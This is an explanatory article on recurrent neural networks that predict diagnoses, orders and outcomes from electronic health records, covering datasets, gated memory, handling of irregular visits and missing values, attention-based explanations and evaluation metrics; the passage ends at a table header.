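# Recurrent neural networks for clinical decisions and patient trajectories: how they work and how reliable their predictions are

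## How does a recurrent network read a patient's record?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a machine-learning model that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Computer scientists proposed the design in the 1980s for time series, and it later became a standard tool for speech recognition and translation. In medicine, the sequence is a patient trajectory, meaning the diagnoses, procedures, drugs and test results in one person's record, in chronological order. The network uses the record so far to estimate what comes next, such as a diagnosis at the next visit, a drug the doctor will order, or an outcome like kidney injury or death.

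Medical research on these networks grew quickly from 2015. *Deep Representation Learning of Patient Data from Electronic Health Records (EHR)* (Si, Du and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 studies that used many-layered neural networks to turn records into numerical descriptions of patients. Thirteen used the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and eleven used the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the two common kinds of RNN. A later design, the transformer, compares all events in a sequence directly instead of reading them one by one, and it now dominates language processing. Researchers still use RNNs as a baseline for newer models. For example, *MiGHT-EHR* (Rayas, Wang and Turaga, 2026) compared a new transformer-based network with a GRU and other methods on hospital records.

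### The record and where researchers get it

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's or practice's digital file of a patient's timestamped diagnoses, orders, results and notes. Hospitals bought EHR systems to archive information and send bills, and their use in research came later. In the United States, a 2009 law offered $30 billion in incentives to adopt them. *Deep EHR* (Shickel, Tighe and colleagues, 2017) reported that nearly 84% of American hospitals had at least a basic system, nine times the share in 2008.

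Much of the record consists of codes, which are standard labels for things that happen in care. Shickel and colleagues counted about 68,000 codes for diagnoses in ICD-10 (such as I509 for heart failure), 9,641 for procedures in CPT, 80,868 for laboratory observations in LOINC and 116,075 for medications in RxNorm. The record also contains measurements, such as blood pressure, and free text, such as discharge summaries.

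For privacy reasons, most of these records stay in the institutions that made them, so much of the research uses two public collections centred on intensive care units (ICUs). One of them, MIMIC, comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The older version, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (PhysioNet, 2016), holds data on over 40,000 critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012, and many of the founding studies used it. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), runs from 2008 to 2022 and covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 ICU stays. It also includes the emergency department, and 141,175 of its people were seen only there. To protect privacy, the curators shifted each patient's dates by a random offset. Intervals within one patient's record remain exact, but researchers can date a stay only to within about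 three years.

The eICU database covers more hospitals than MIMIC-III but a much shorter period. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues describe it in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (2018). The data come from a remote-monitoring service that the manufacturer Philips runs for American hospitals, and they cover 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients in 335 intensive-care units at 208 hospitals during 2014 and 2015. Hospitals filled it in unevenly, and only 152 of them have any entries for drug infusions. The Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-III did not take part in the service, so testing a MIMIC-III network on eICU shows how well it predicts at hospitals it was not trained on. Testing it on MIMIC-IV is a much weaker test, because both MIMIC databases come from the same Boston hospital and their years overlap, although Rayas and colleagues call them "two independent hospital databases".

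Every entry in a patient's record has a time, but the times mean different things. In eICU, the time of a laboratory result is when staff drew the sample. A drug can have two times, one for the order and one for the dose. MIMIC-IV has both for recent years because nurses scan the patient's wristband and the medication at the bedside. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that trained coders assign hospital diagnosis codes for billing after reading the signed notes, up to 39 for one stay. The codes therefore describe the whole stay and did not exist while the patient was still in the hospital. A network can use them to predict the next admission, but if it uses them to predict an event on the second day of the same stay, it relies on information that was not available that day.

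### From codes to numbers

A network can only do arithmetic, so each visit has to become a list of numbers. *Doctor AI* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2015) shows the usual method. Its data covered 263,706 primary-care patients of Sutter Health, a Californian group practice, with an average of about 55 visits each and 38,594 distinct codes in total. The researchers gave each code a fixed position in a list of that length. For each visit, they wrote a 1 at the positions of the codes that occurred and a 0 everywhere else. An average visit had 3.22 codes, so its list had about three ones and more than 38,000 zeros.

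This list ignores the order of codes within a visit. It also doesn't record quantities. A code for hypertension sets its position to 1 whether the blood pressure was 150 or 210. Networks that use laboratory values and vital signs add positions for the measured numbers, and their designers must decide what to enter when a measurement wasn't taken.

The network then shrinks the list using an embedding, a table with one row per code and, typically, a hundred to a few hundred columns. It adds together the rows for the codes that occurred in a visit, so a visit with three codes becomes, say, 200 numbers instead of 38,594. The rows can start out random, and training then adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Choi and colleagues also tried training the rows beforehand with Skip-gram, a language-processing method that learns to predict each item's neighbours, here the five codes on either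 side. Codes with similar neighbours get similar rows. The rows for hypertension, obesity and high blood lipids ended up near one another and away from those for pneumonia and bronchitis.

Researchers can also merge codes by hand before feeding them to the network. MIMIC-IV spans the American change from ICD-9 to ICD-10, so the same illness has different codes before and after the switch. Rayas and colleagues mapped the dataset's 28,562 diagnosis codes to 280 clinical categories, which puts both codes for an illness in the same category. Choi and colleagues kept the full input codes and merged only the codes to be predicted. Pulmonary tuberculosis alone had 70 subcategories, and they judged that a warning of tuberculosis was enough for a doctor. After merging, the network had 1,183 diagnosis groups and 595 drug classes to predict.

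### The hidden state, and why it fades

After each visit the network updates its hidden state, the list of numbers in which it keeps its summary of the patient so far. In the simplest RNN the rule is:

```
h_new = tanh(W·x + U·h_old + b)
```

Here x is the embedded visit, h_old is the state before it, and h_new is the state after it. W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh is a function that maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The same W, U and b apply at every visit and for every patient, so one network can handle a record of two visits or two hundred. The state in *Doctor AI* had 2,000 numbers, none of which needs to correspond to anything a clinician would name.

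In practice, a simple recurrent network loses facts from earlier visits, though its state can in principle carry them forward indefinitely. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) explains why in detail. The influence of one visit on the state many visits later is a product, with one factor for each step in between. If the state is a single number, each factor is the recurrent weight U times the slope of the squeezing curve. Some networks use the sigmoid curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and has a slope of at most one quarter. With a recurrent weight of 1, less than a millionth of the original influence then remains after ten visits.

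The standard training method, backpropagation through time, treats the network as a stack of copies, one per visit, and sends a correction signal back through them to find which weights caused an error. The signal is multiplied by the same factors along the way, so it shrinks too, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. A diagnosis from thirty visits ago may matter a great deal for today's risk, but the weights that would have preserved it receive almost no correction, so the network never learns the link.

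Factors above 1 cause the opposite problem. 1.1 to the fiftieth power is about 117, and one huge correction can wreck what the network has learned. Pascanu and colleagues proposed a simple remedy: scale the correction down whenever it exceeds a set size. This cannot restore a signal that has already vanished, and the more lasting solution was to change the update rule.

### Gates

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced what became the GRU while working on translation from English to French. In the form that Choi and colleagues used for patients, which adds the constants b, it has four lines:

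```
reset gate:   r = sigmoid(W_r·x + U_r·h_old + b_r)
update gate:  z = sigmoid(W_z·x + U_z·h_old + b_z)
candidate:    c = tanh(W·x + U·(r × h_old) + b)
new state:    h_new = z × h_old + (1 − z) × c
```

The sign × means multiplication entry by entry, so each entry of the state has its own r and z. The sigmoid keeps both between 0 and 1.

The reset gate r controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate, the proposed replacement. When r is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on today's visit. The update gate z then sets the mix of old state and candidate, from all candidate at 0 to all old state at 1. If a patient with heart failure comes in with a sprained wrist, a well-trained network could keep z high for the entries that carry the cardiac history and low for those that track recent complaints. Both gates depend on the visit and the old state, so the same code can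 have different effects in two patients.

The last line makes it possible to prevent the fading. It multiplies the old state directly by z, without passing it through a squeezing curve, to carry it into the new state. If z stays at 0.98, 36% of the original value remains after fifty visits. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) explains the benefit in terms of training, where gated units contain paths along which the product of factors stays close to 1. Cho and colleagues reported that an ordinary tanh unit without gates gave no meaningful result in their early experiments. The equations don't guarantee long memory, though, because training still has to find the right values for z.

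The LSTM dates from 1997 and has more parts than the GRU. It keeps two lists of numbers, an internal cell and a visible state. In its usual modern form, a forget gate scales the old cell, an input gate scales the new material, and the network adds the two. An output gate then sets how much of the cell shows in the visible state. A GRU uses one number, z, to scale both the old and the new, so keeping more of the old means taking in less of the new, whereas an LSTM can keep all of the old value and add all of the new one. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes the original idea as a connection from the cell to itself with a fixed weight of 1, which keeps the correction signal from shrinking as it travels back through earlier steps. Choi and colleagues preferred the GRU because earlier comparisons had found that its simpler design performed similarly.

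### A worked example

This example uses a GRU whose state, h, is a single number that starts at 0. The final layer turns the state into a risk with the formula sigmoid(3h − 3). The values of z and of the candidate are invented; in a real network, the equations above would compute them from the codes of each visit.

| Visit | z | Candidate | New state | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 14% |
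| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.35 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.735 | 31% |

The second visit barely changes the state because z is high, while the third changes it a lot. Of the final 0.735, the third visit contributes 0.63 and the first still contributes 0.108, which is its original 0.40 multiplied by 0.9 and then by 0.3. If the update gate had stayed at 0.9 on the third visit, the same alarming candidate would have raised the state only to 0.405 and the risk to 14%, so the gate matters as much as the content of the visit.

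### Training and testing

The weights start out roughly random, and the first predictions are worthless. Training runs the network over a patient's visits, compares each prediction with what the record shows next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The usual error measure, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. In the example, a predicted risk of 31% gives an error of 1.17 if the event follows and 0.37 if it does not. When the target is the next visit, nobody has to label the data because the record contains the answer, and a patient with 55 visits provides 54 training examples. Choi and colleagues trained their network on each training patient's record 20 times.

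A network this large can fit the quirks of individual patients. With a state of 2,000 numbers, a single GRU layer has 12 million weights in its three U tables alone. Testing whether the network learned something general requires patients it wasn't trained on, so Choi and colleagues trained on 85% of their patients and tested on the other 15%.

Rayas and colleagues split their data by visit, so one person's visits could appear in both the training and test data. They also reported each method at the point in training where it scored best on the test data. Both choices tend to inflate the results. It is better to split by patient and to set aside a third group, the validation set, for choosing the final version of the model. Even then, the test patients usually come from the same hospital and the same years as the rest.

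### What the network predicts

The hidden state is only a summary, and a final layer converts it into a prediction. Studies differ in what that layer predicts, which affects how to interpret a score.

Many networks predict all the codes that staff will record at the patient's next visit. *Doctor AI* scores each of its 1,778 diagnosis and drug groups, and a separate output estimates the time until that visit. The scores come from a softmax function, which makes them add up to 1 across all groups. A visit usually has several codes, so the network cannot give each of them a score near 1, even when all are practically certain. The scores can therefore be used to rank the codes, but not as the probability that each code will appear.

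Other networks use the same arithmetic to predict the clinician's next action, such as ordering a drug or a test. A correct prediction means that the network matched what the clinician did, which may not have been the best choice.

The remaining large group predicts a named outcome within a time window, for example death within 48 hours or readmission within 30 days. One sigmoid output is enough, as in the worked example. The designers have to decide in advance when the prediction is made, how long the window is, and which entries in the record count as the event. Changing any of these changes the difficulty of the task, so two scores for "mortality prediction" may not be comparable.

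### How researchers score the predictions

Recall@k is the common measure for predictions of next codes and next orders. It is the share of the codes that occurred that the network had ranked among its k most likely. If the next visit has four codes and three of them are in the top ten, recall@10 is 75%. A longer list cannot lower the score, because recall@k does not penalize wrong entries. For a visit with three codes, a list of thirty contains at least 27 codes that did not occur, but these do not reduce recall@30.

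A named outcome needs a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Suppose that 1,000 patients include 50 who go on to have the event, and that the network raises 100 alarms:

| | Event followed | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No alarm | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of events that the alarms caught, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of event-free patients who triggered no alarm, 880 of 950, or 93%. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of alarms followed by an event, 30 of 100, or 30%. A nurse answering these alarms would therefore find that seven in ten are false, despite the high specificity. Lowering the threshold would catch more events but usually reduce the PPV.

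Two other metrics measure performance across all thresholds. The AUROC is the chance that a random patient who has the event gets a higher score than a random patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUPRC summarises how precision changes with recall as the threshold falls. For random scores, it roughly equals the event's frequency, which would be 0.05 in the table.

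The comparison by Rayas and colleagues shows why an AUPRC means little without the event's frequency. GRASP, one of the older networks they tested, did no better than chance on MIMIC-IV, with an AUROC of 0.50 for death and 0.51 for readmission. Its AUPRC was 0.018 for death and 0.51 for readmission, and the two differed only because death was rare in those data and readmission was not.

All of these measures except the threshold counts depend only on the order of the scores. None of them tests calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a network is well calibrated, about 31 in 100 patients given a risk of 31% will go on to have the event.

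## How do these networks cope with irregular visits and missing tests?

A standard RNN computes its new hidden state from the current visit and the old hidden state, and does not use the time between visits. Suppose two patients each have chest pain, a normal heart scan, then chest pain again, one within a week and the other over nine years. The network computes the same hidden state and the same risk for both. Leaving out time does little harm with sentences, where the next word is always one step away, but visits to a doctor can be days or years apart.

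Researchers usually divide a hospital stay into equal slots, such as one hour each, and give the network one value per measurement per slot. Most slots are empty because staff don't draw blood every hour. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, used two intensive-care datasets in which more than 80% of the values were missing. Designers fill such gaps with zero, the average across patients or the last known value. The network's input then doesn't directly show whether a value was measured or filled in.

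### Building time into the memory

The simplest way to handle irregular visits is to give the network the elapsed time as an extra input, as *Doctor AI* did. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) tried this when predicting heart failure, using the logarithm of the days since the first visit. It raised the AUROC by 0.003, less than the standard error of about 0.008 on each score.

With time as a mere input, the network has to learn from scratch what a gap means. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting healthcare trajectories from medical records*, instead built forgetting into an LSTM. Their network, DeepCare, takes the forget gate, which sets how much of the old cell survives, and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks with the days since the last admission:

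```
factor = 1 / log(e + days)
```

The logarithm is natural and e is about 2.718, so the factor is 1 when no time has passed. It falls to 0.76 after a day, 0.29 after 30 days and 0.17 after a year, then changes little, reaching 0.12 after ten years. The forget gate cannot exceed 1, so a one-year gap removes at least 83% of everything in the cell, whether it records a chronic disease such as diabetes or a temporary injury such as a broken wrist.

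Pham and colleagues knew that chronic illness doesn't behave this way, so they offered a second version that feeds days/60, (days/180)² and (days/365)³ into the forget gate, each with learned weights. A long gap can then close the gate for some entries of the cell and open it for others. After training, the 40 entries split into those two patterns.

The DeepCare paper tested both versions on admissions to a large regional hospital in Australia between 2002 and 2013. For patients with diabetes, each network predicted one diagnosis for the next admission. An ordinary LSTM was right 65.7% of the time and DeepCare with the fixed decay 64.9%, so discounting old memory this way did not help. The best DeepCare variant reached 66.2%, but its lead over the ordinary LSTM was well within the margin of error.

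Timing mattered more for unplanned readmission within a year. The F-score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 75.9% for the LSTM, 77.1% for DeepCare with the fixed decay and 79.0% for DeepCare with the learned decay. DeepCare also models treatments and pools the patient's past states over several time spans, so its lead over the LSTM could have several causes. The two DeepCare versions differ only in how they handle time, so the 1.9-point gap between them is the clearest evidence for the learned decay. Among mental-health patients, for whom the readmission window was three months, switching from the fixed to the learned decay added only about 0.2 points.

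Baytas, Xiao and colleagues took a middle course in *Patient Subtyping via Time-Aware LSTM Networks* (2017). Their T-LSTM splits the old cell into two parts and discounts only one:

```
short-term part = tanh(W_d·cell + b_d)
long-term part  = cell − short-term part
adjusted cell   = long-term part + g × short-term part
```

Here g is a factor that shrinks as the gap grows, and DeepCare's formula can be used for it. Suppose an entry of the cell is 0.8, and the network splits it into a short-term part of 0.5 and a long-term part of 0.3. After a year, g is about 0.17, so the adjusted value is 0.3 + 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.385, whereas DeepCare's fixed decay would leave at most 0.136. The adjusted value cannot fall below 0.3, however long the gap. But the network learns W_d and b_d during training, and nothing in the formulas guarantees that the short-term part corresponds to passing illnesses.

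Researchers still modify recurrent cells to handle irregular visits. *Capture Timing-Attention of Events in Clinical Time Series* (Li, Hou and Zhang, February 2026) adds a "time-transformation gate" to an LSTM. After each ordinary update, the gate multiplies the cell state by e^(−γ), where γ = W_γ·t + b_γ and t is the number of days since the patient's cancer diagnosis. A positive γ shrinks the cell state and a negative γ enlarges it, whereas a forget gate cannot enlarge it. Each patient has their own W_γ and b_γ, so the effect of time can differ between patients.

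The test used the records of 3,276 people with breast cancer to predict when each would be diagnosed with heart disease, a common complication of the treatment. The AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.91 for three kinds of heart disease. With the personal coefficients set to zero, it dropped to about 0.65, about the same as TA-RNN, a time-aware recurrent network from 2024. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the personal timing information came from the true outcome date rather than the record. A new patient has no outcome date yet, so the lower figure is the relevant one for prediction.

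An ordinary LSTM scored 0.59 on the same task. When γ is zero, the new gate multiplies by 1, which leaves the structure of an ordinary LSTM. The lead of the model with the new gate must therefore come from how training shaped the other weights, or from some difference in set-up. Li and colleagues also argue that only an LSTM can support such a gate, because a GRU's state decays exponentially. This seems too strong, since in their own derivation the forget gate also shrinks the LSTM's cell at every step, and a GRU whose update gate stays near 1 keeps its state in much the same way.

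### Thirteen measurements, 128 diagnoses

In *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lipton, Elkan and colleagues (2015) first tested LSTMs on irregular clinical measurements of this kind. Their data covered 10,401 stays in the pediatric intensive care unit at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, with 13 measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure, glucose and urine output. The network processed each stay hour by hour and then predicted which of 128 diagnoses applied. The researchers filled each gap with the previous value, or with the next one if there was no previous value, and entered a normal value for any measurement that staff had never taken. Filling a gap with a later value was acceptable because the task was to recognise diagnoses from the complete stay, but a forecast made this way would use information that wasn't yet available.

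The baselines were logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a sigmoid, and an ordinary neural network without recurrence. Each ran once on raw data from the first and last six hours and once on 143 features that experts consider informative, such as the minimum, maximum and slope of each measurement. The AUROC below pools all pairs of patient and diagnosis, so a model can score well above 0.5 just by giving common diagnoses higher probabilities than rare ones.

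| Model | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses ranked by frequency only | 0.713 |
| Logistic regression, expert features | 0.829 |
| Ordinary network, expert features | 0.855 |
| Plain LSTM, hourly data | 0.824 |
| Best LSTM, hourly data | 0.856 |

The plain LSTM performed worse than even logistic regression, but two changes to its training closed the gap. Dropout switches off random connections during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Target replication trains the network to predict the diagnoses at every hour instead of only at the end, so the error signal passes back through fewer steps. The final lead of 0.001 over the ordinary network, on about 1,040 test stays, is too small to count as a difference. The LSTM therefore matched the network that used expert features, without anyone having to design features for it. Averaging the two models' predictions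 did better than either alone (0.861), so they had learned partly different things.

The scores also look more modest when the predictions are treated as a list of suggestions. On average, 1.17 of the best LSTM's ten most likely diagnoses were correct. A list of the ten most common diagnoses would have included 0.79 correct ones, and a perfect list would have included 2.28, the average number of diagnoses per patient.

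### Missing values as information

Doctors usually have a reason for ordering a blood gas test, so the gaps in a record carry information about the patient. Statisticians call this informative missingness. In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) reused the same 10,401 stays and gave the network 13 more inputs per hour, each set to 1 if the corresponding value was filled in and 0 if staff had measured it.

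Logistic regression can use an indicator for a missing measurement only to learn one substitute value, which it applies to every patient. If the weight of heart rate is w and the weight of its indicator is θ, switching on the indicator has the same effect as entering a heart rate of θ/w. An RNN can treat the same gap differently depending on the patient's earlier data. For example, heart rate may be missing for one patient because they went for a walk and for another because of an emergency.

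The best LSTM filled gaps with zeros and used missing-data indicators, reaching a pooled AUROC of 0.873. Without the indicators, filling with zeros gave 0.866, slightly better than carrying the last value forward (0.860). Lipton and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to recognise an exact zero as a missing value. If so, a network can still use the pattern of testing when the indicators are left out.

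They also trained an LSTM on the indicators alone, which show which measurements staff took each hour but not values such as heart rate or glucose level. It still reached 0.841, better than logistic regression with both the raw measurements and the indicators (0.824). For children on dialysis for end-stage kidney disease, the indicators alone gave an AUROC of 0.90 and the measurements alone 0.85. For seizure disorders, the measurements did better, with 0.76 against 0.64 for the indicators. Many of the 128 diagnoses had only a handful of test cases, so the individual figures are rough, but the overall result is hard to dismiss. Much of what such a network learns is the behaviour of the staff, which can change.

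### GRU-D

Che and colleagues built the missing values into the GRU itself. Their network, GRU-D, keeps two extra lists. The mask m has a 1 for each measurement that staff took at this step and a 0 for each that they did not, the reverse of Lipton's indicators. The interval δ is the time since the last actual measurement of each variable. Both enter the calculation before the usual gates do:

```
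decay weight:   γ = exp(−max(0, W_γ·δ + b_γ))
filled input:   x' = m × x + (1 − m) × (γ_x × x_last + (1 − γ_x) × x_mean)
faded state:    h' = γ_h × h_old

reset gate:     r = sigmoid(W_r·x' + U_r·h' + V_r·m + b_r)
update gate:    z = sigmoid(W_z·x' + U_z·h' + V_z·m + b_z)
candidate:      c = tanh(W·x' + U·(r × h') + V·m + b)
new state:      h_new = z × h' + (1 − z) × c
```

Che and colleagues swap z and 1 − z in the last line, which makes no difference to what the network can learn. The decay weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the interval grows. The network computes it twice with separate weights, as γ_x for the inputs and as γ_h for the hidden state. If a measurement exists, m is 1 and the second line leaves it unchanged. If the measurement is missing, the line mixes the last measured value with the average over the training patients.

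Take creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A patient's last result was 2.0 and the average is 1.0. Suppose training has set the decay rate for creatinine to 0.085 per hour, with b_γ at zero:

| Hours since the test | m | γ_x | Input to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not needed | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.6 |
| 27 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.1 |

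The rule assumes that the body tends to return to its normal state. This suits a brief fever better than kidney failure, in which creatinine can stay high between tests. The network can partly compensate because the mask also goes into the gates, which lets it treat a filled-in 1.1 differently from a measured one, and because each variable has its own learned rate. In a network that Che and colleagues trained to predict death, most rates were close to zero, meaning that the network kept using the last measured value. The exceptions were weight, temperature, breathing rate and the acidity of arterial blood. Weight usually changes slowly, unlike the other three, so the learned rates probably reflect more than physiology.

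The main test used the first 48 hours of 19,714 admissions in MIMIC-III, with 99 variables, to predict which patients would later die in the hospital. There were 1,716 deaths. Che and colleagues gave the GRU networks similar numbers of weights, so the comparison isolates what each piece of information adds:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GRU, gaps filled with the average | 0.825 |
| The same, plus time intervals | 0.827 |
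| The same, plus mask | 0.837 |
| The same, plus both | 0.838 |
| GRU-D | 0.853 |
| Best random forest | 0.834 |

A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, beat the GRU that had no information about gaps. Most of the improvement from extra inputs came from the mask and almost none from the intervals. The intervals seem to have helped only when used in the decay formulas. GRU-D also matched a random forest's 48-hour result with 36 hours of data. Its advantage nearly disappeared on a different task with the same admissions, recognising 20 categories of diagnosis (0.712 against 0.711 for the plain GRU with mask and intervals).

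GRU-D depends on the gaps being informative, and Che and colleagues warn that it may help little or even fail when they are not. It also needs a previously observed value to start from. *In-Advance Prediction of Pressure Ulcers via Deep-Learning-Based Robust Missing Value Imputation* describes this as a weakness in records with very high missing rates, where a variable's first value is often missing.

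### Attention, and whether it explains a prediction

Decay factors and gates all act on one running summary. With attention, the network keeps a description of every visit, gives each a learned weight and adds the weighted descriptions together, so a distant visit can influence the prediction more directly. RETAIN, the heart-failure network by Choi and colleagues, uses attention to let a doctor see which visits contributed to a prediction.

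In the usual design the weights apply to hidden states. The state at the fifth visit already contains traces of the first four, so a high weight on it doesn't show that the fifth visit mattered. RETAIN keeps the visits apart by embedding each one as a list v that depends on that visit's codes alone. Two RNNs then read these lists from the latest visit back to the first. One produces a single weight α for each visit, and a softmax makes these add up to 1. The other produces a list β for each visit, with a number between −1 and 1 for every position in v. The rest is multiplication and addition:

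```
summary = sum over visits j of  α_j × β_j × v_j
risk    = sigmoid(W·summary + b)

contribution of code k at visit j = α_j × W·(β_j × E_k)
```

E_k is the row for code k in the embedding table. The sum of the contributions and the constant b equals the score inside the sigmoid.

Choi and colleagues compare reading visits in reverse order to the way a doctor starts with the most recent notes. Reading backwards also lets new visits change the importance of old ones. An RNN that reads forwards processes the first visit before the others, so it would give that visit the same raw score no matter what happened later. But the order may not matter everywhere. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose in people with diabetes and found no benefit from the reverse order.

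The main test compared 3,884 Sutter Health patients who developed heart failure with 28,903 who did not, using 18 months of codes. RETAIN and a two-layer GRU both had an AUROC of 0.871, against 0.790 for logistic regression on code counts, so RETAIN could list each code's contribution without being less accurate than the GRU. As an example, Choi and colleagues picked one patient with early skin problems and later heart problems. RETAIN predicted a risk of 24.7%, to which the skin codes contributed little and the heart codes a lot. The risk fell to 9.0% when they fed in the same visits in reverse order, and to 21.7% when they added two heart drugs to the original record.

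In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace challenged the general claim that attention weights explain predictions. They trained recurrent networks with attention on several kinds of text, including hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. But the weights correlated only weakly with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For many texts, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

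Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one text at a time while holding the rest of the network fixed, and a trained network might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the original network's weights to a simpler one that reads each word in isolation. The simpler network did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights did contain information about which words mattered. They added that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not refute the first.

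RETAIN avoids part of the objection because its weights multiply the codes, not a state that mixes several visits. But its contributions are calculated with α and β held fixed, even though both depend on the codes. Deleting an arrhythmia code with a contribution of 0.5 would also change the weights on other visits, so the score could fall by more than 0.5 or hardly at all. The weights shifted like this in the heart-drug example, where adding the drugs also reduced the contributions of the heart-valve and arrhythmia codes at the last visit.

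Accuracy also doesn't show which explanation of a prediction is right. Another network in the same study, which applied attention to hidden states, scored 0.872, so two networks can predict equally well while giving the same inputs different weight. The skin codes contributed little to RETAIN's prediction for one patient, which makes its explanation plausible to a doctor, but a plausible explanation can still be wrong about how the network reached its prediction. A more direct check would be to delete each code in turn, run the network again and compare the change in predicted risk with the contribution shown for that code.

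## How well do they predict the next diagnosis and the clinician's next order?

Networks that read coded records are most often tested on predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, 2025) reviewed 84 studies covering 128 prediction tasks. Next-visit diagnosis was the most common task (30), followed by heart failure (18) and death (17). RNNs were the main model in 47 of the studies and transformers in 22.

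### Doctor AI

*Doctor AI*, the GRU that Choi and colleagues trained on Californian primary-care records, was one of the first networks to try to predict every diagnosis and drug at once. At each visit, it ranks groups of diagnoses and drugs by how likely they are to be recorded at the next visit, and estimates when that visit will be. The patients came from a study comparing people with and without heart failure, so they are probably older and sicker than the practice's patients in general.

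Choi and colleagues compared the network with four simpler methods. Two need no training. One repeats the codes from the patient's last visit, and the other lists the codes that have occurred most often in the patient's past. The remaining two, logistic regression and a neural network without recurrence, used the combined codes from the last five visits.

| Method | Diagnoses, recall@10 | Diagnoses, recall@30 | Drugs, recall@10 | Drugs, recall@30 |
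|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's most frequent past codes | 56.6% | 71.7% | 63.0% | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression | 43.2% | 60.8% | 45.8% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary neural network | 46.7% | 64.0% | 47.6% | 70.9% |
| Best *Doctor AI* network for diagnoses | 64.3% | 79.6% | 68.2% | 85.5% |

The GRU did best throughout. For diagnoses, the list of past codes came second, far ahead of both trained baselines, partly because the list covered the whole record, 55 visits on average, while the baselines used only five visits. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much recurrence adds over a simpler model with the same history.

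A list of past codes can only contain diagnoses that the patient has had before. It found 71.7% of the diagnoses at the next visit, so at least that share were repeats. The GRU's recall was about eight points higher. That gain may include both new diseases and old ones that were ranked too low on the list, and recall does not separate the two. Repeating only the last visit's codes found 29.2% of the diagnoses, because that list is short and doctors don't code a chronic illness at every visit.

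The drug results are more impressive. Lengthening the list of past drugs from 20 to 30 raised its recall only from 69.0% to 70.1%. There were almost no past drugs left to add, so close to 30% of the drug groups were probably new to the patient. The GRU's recall was 85.5%, so it found a good part of these new groups, perhaps half.

The 1,183 diagnosis groups include many that are not diseases, such as vaccination, cancer screening, general check-ups and aftercare. Predicting a vaccination raises recall as much as predicting heart failure does. Choi and colleagues also report some more interesting successes. For one patient whose listed history included visual disturbances and a squint, the network's ten predictions included all four diagnoses of the next visit: migraine, hypertension, an anxiety disorder and "general symptoms". But for an invented patient whose only diagnosis was a rare chromosomal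 disorder, it mostly predicted common codes.

Recall rose as the record grew longer in a test on 5,800 patients with more than 100 visits each. Choi and colleagues suggest that the network's estimate of a patient's condition improves with more visits, or that people who visit often are sicker and so more predictable. A longer record also contains more codes that could recur at the next visit.

The network was much worse at predicting when the next visit would be. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The GRU's R² was about 0.25 for the logarithm of the time to the next visit, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary neural network and 0.07 for the linear model. Choi and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much better from the record alone, because the timing also depends on money, transport and where the patient lives.

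Choi and colleagues later tested next-visit diagnosis with RETAIN, their attention network. They report a recall@10 of 67.7%, compared with 69.1% for a plain RNN, so showing each code's contribution lowered recall by 1.4 points in this test.

### Repeats and new diagnoses

A doctor who can see diabetes in a patient's record gains little from a prediction that it will be coded again. A more useful test counts only diagnoses that are new to the patient. In *EviCare*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped diagnoses into 285 categories and ran this test on MIMIC-III with several networks and Qwen3-8B, a small open language model that received the patient's history as text.

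| Model | Precision@10, all diagnoses | Precision@10, new diagnoses |
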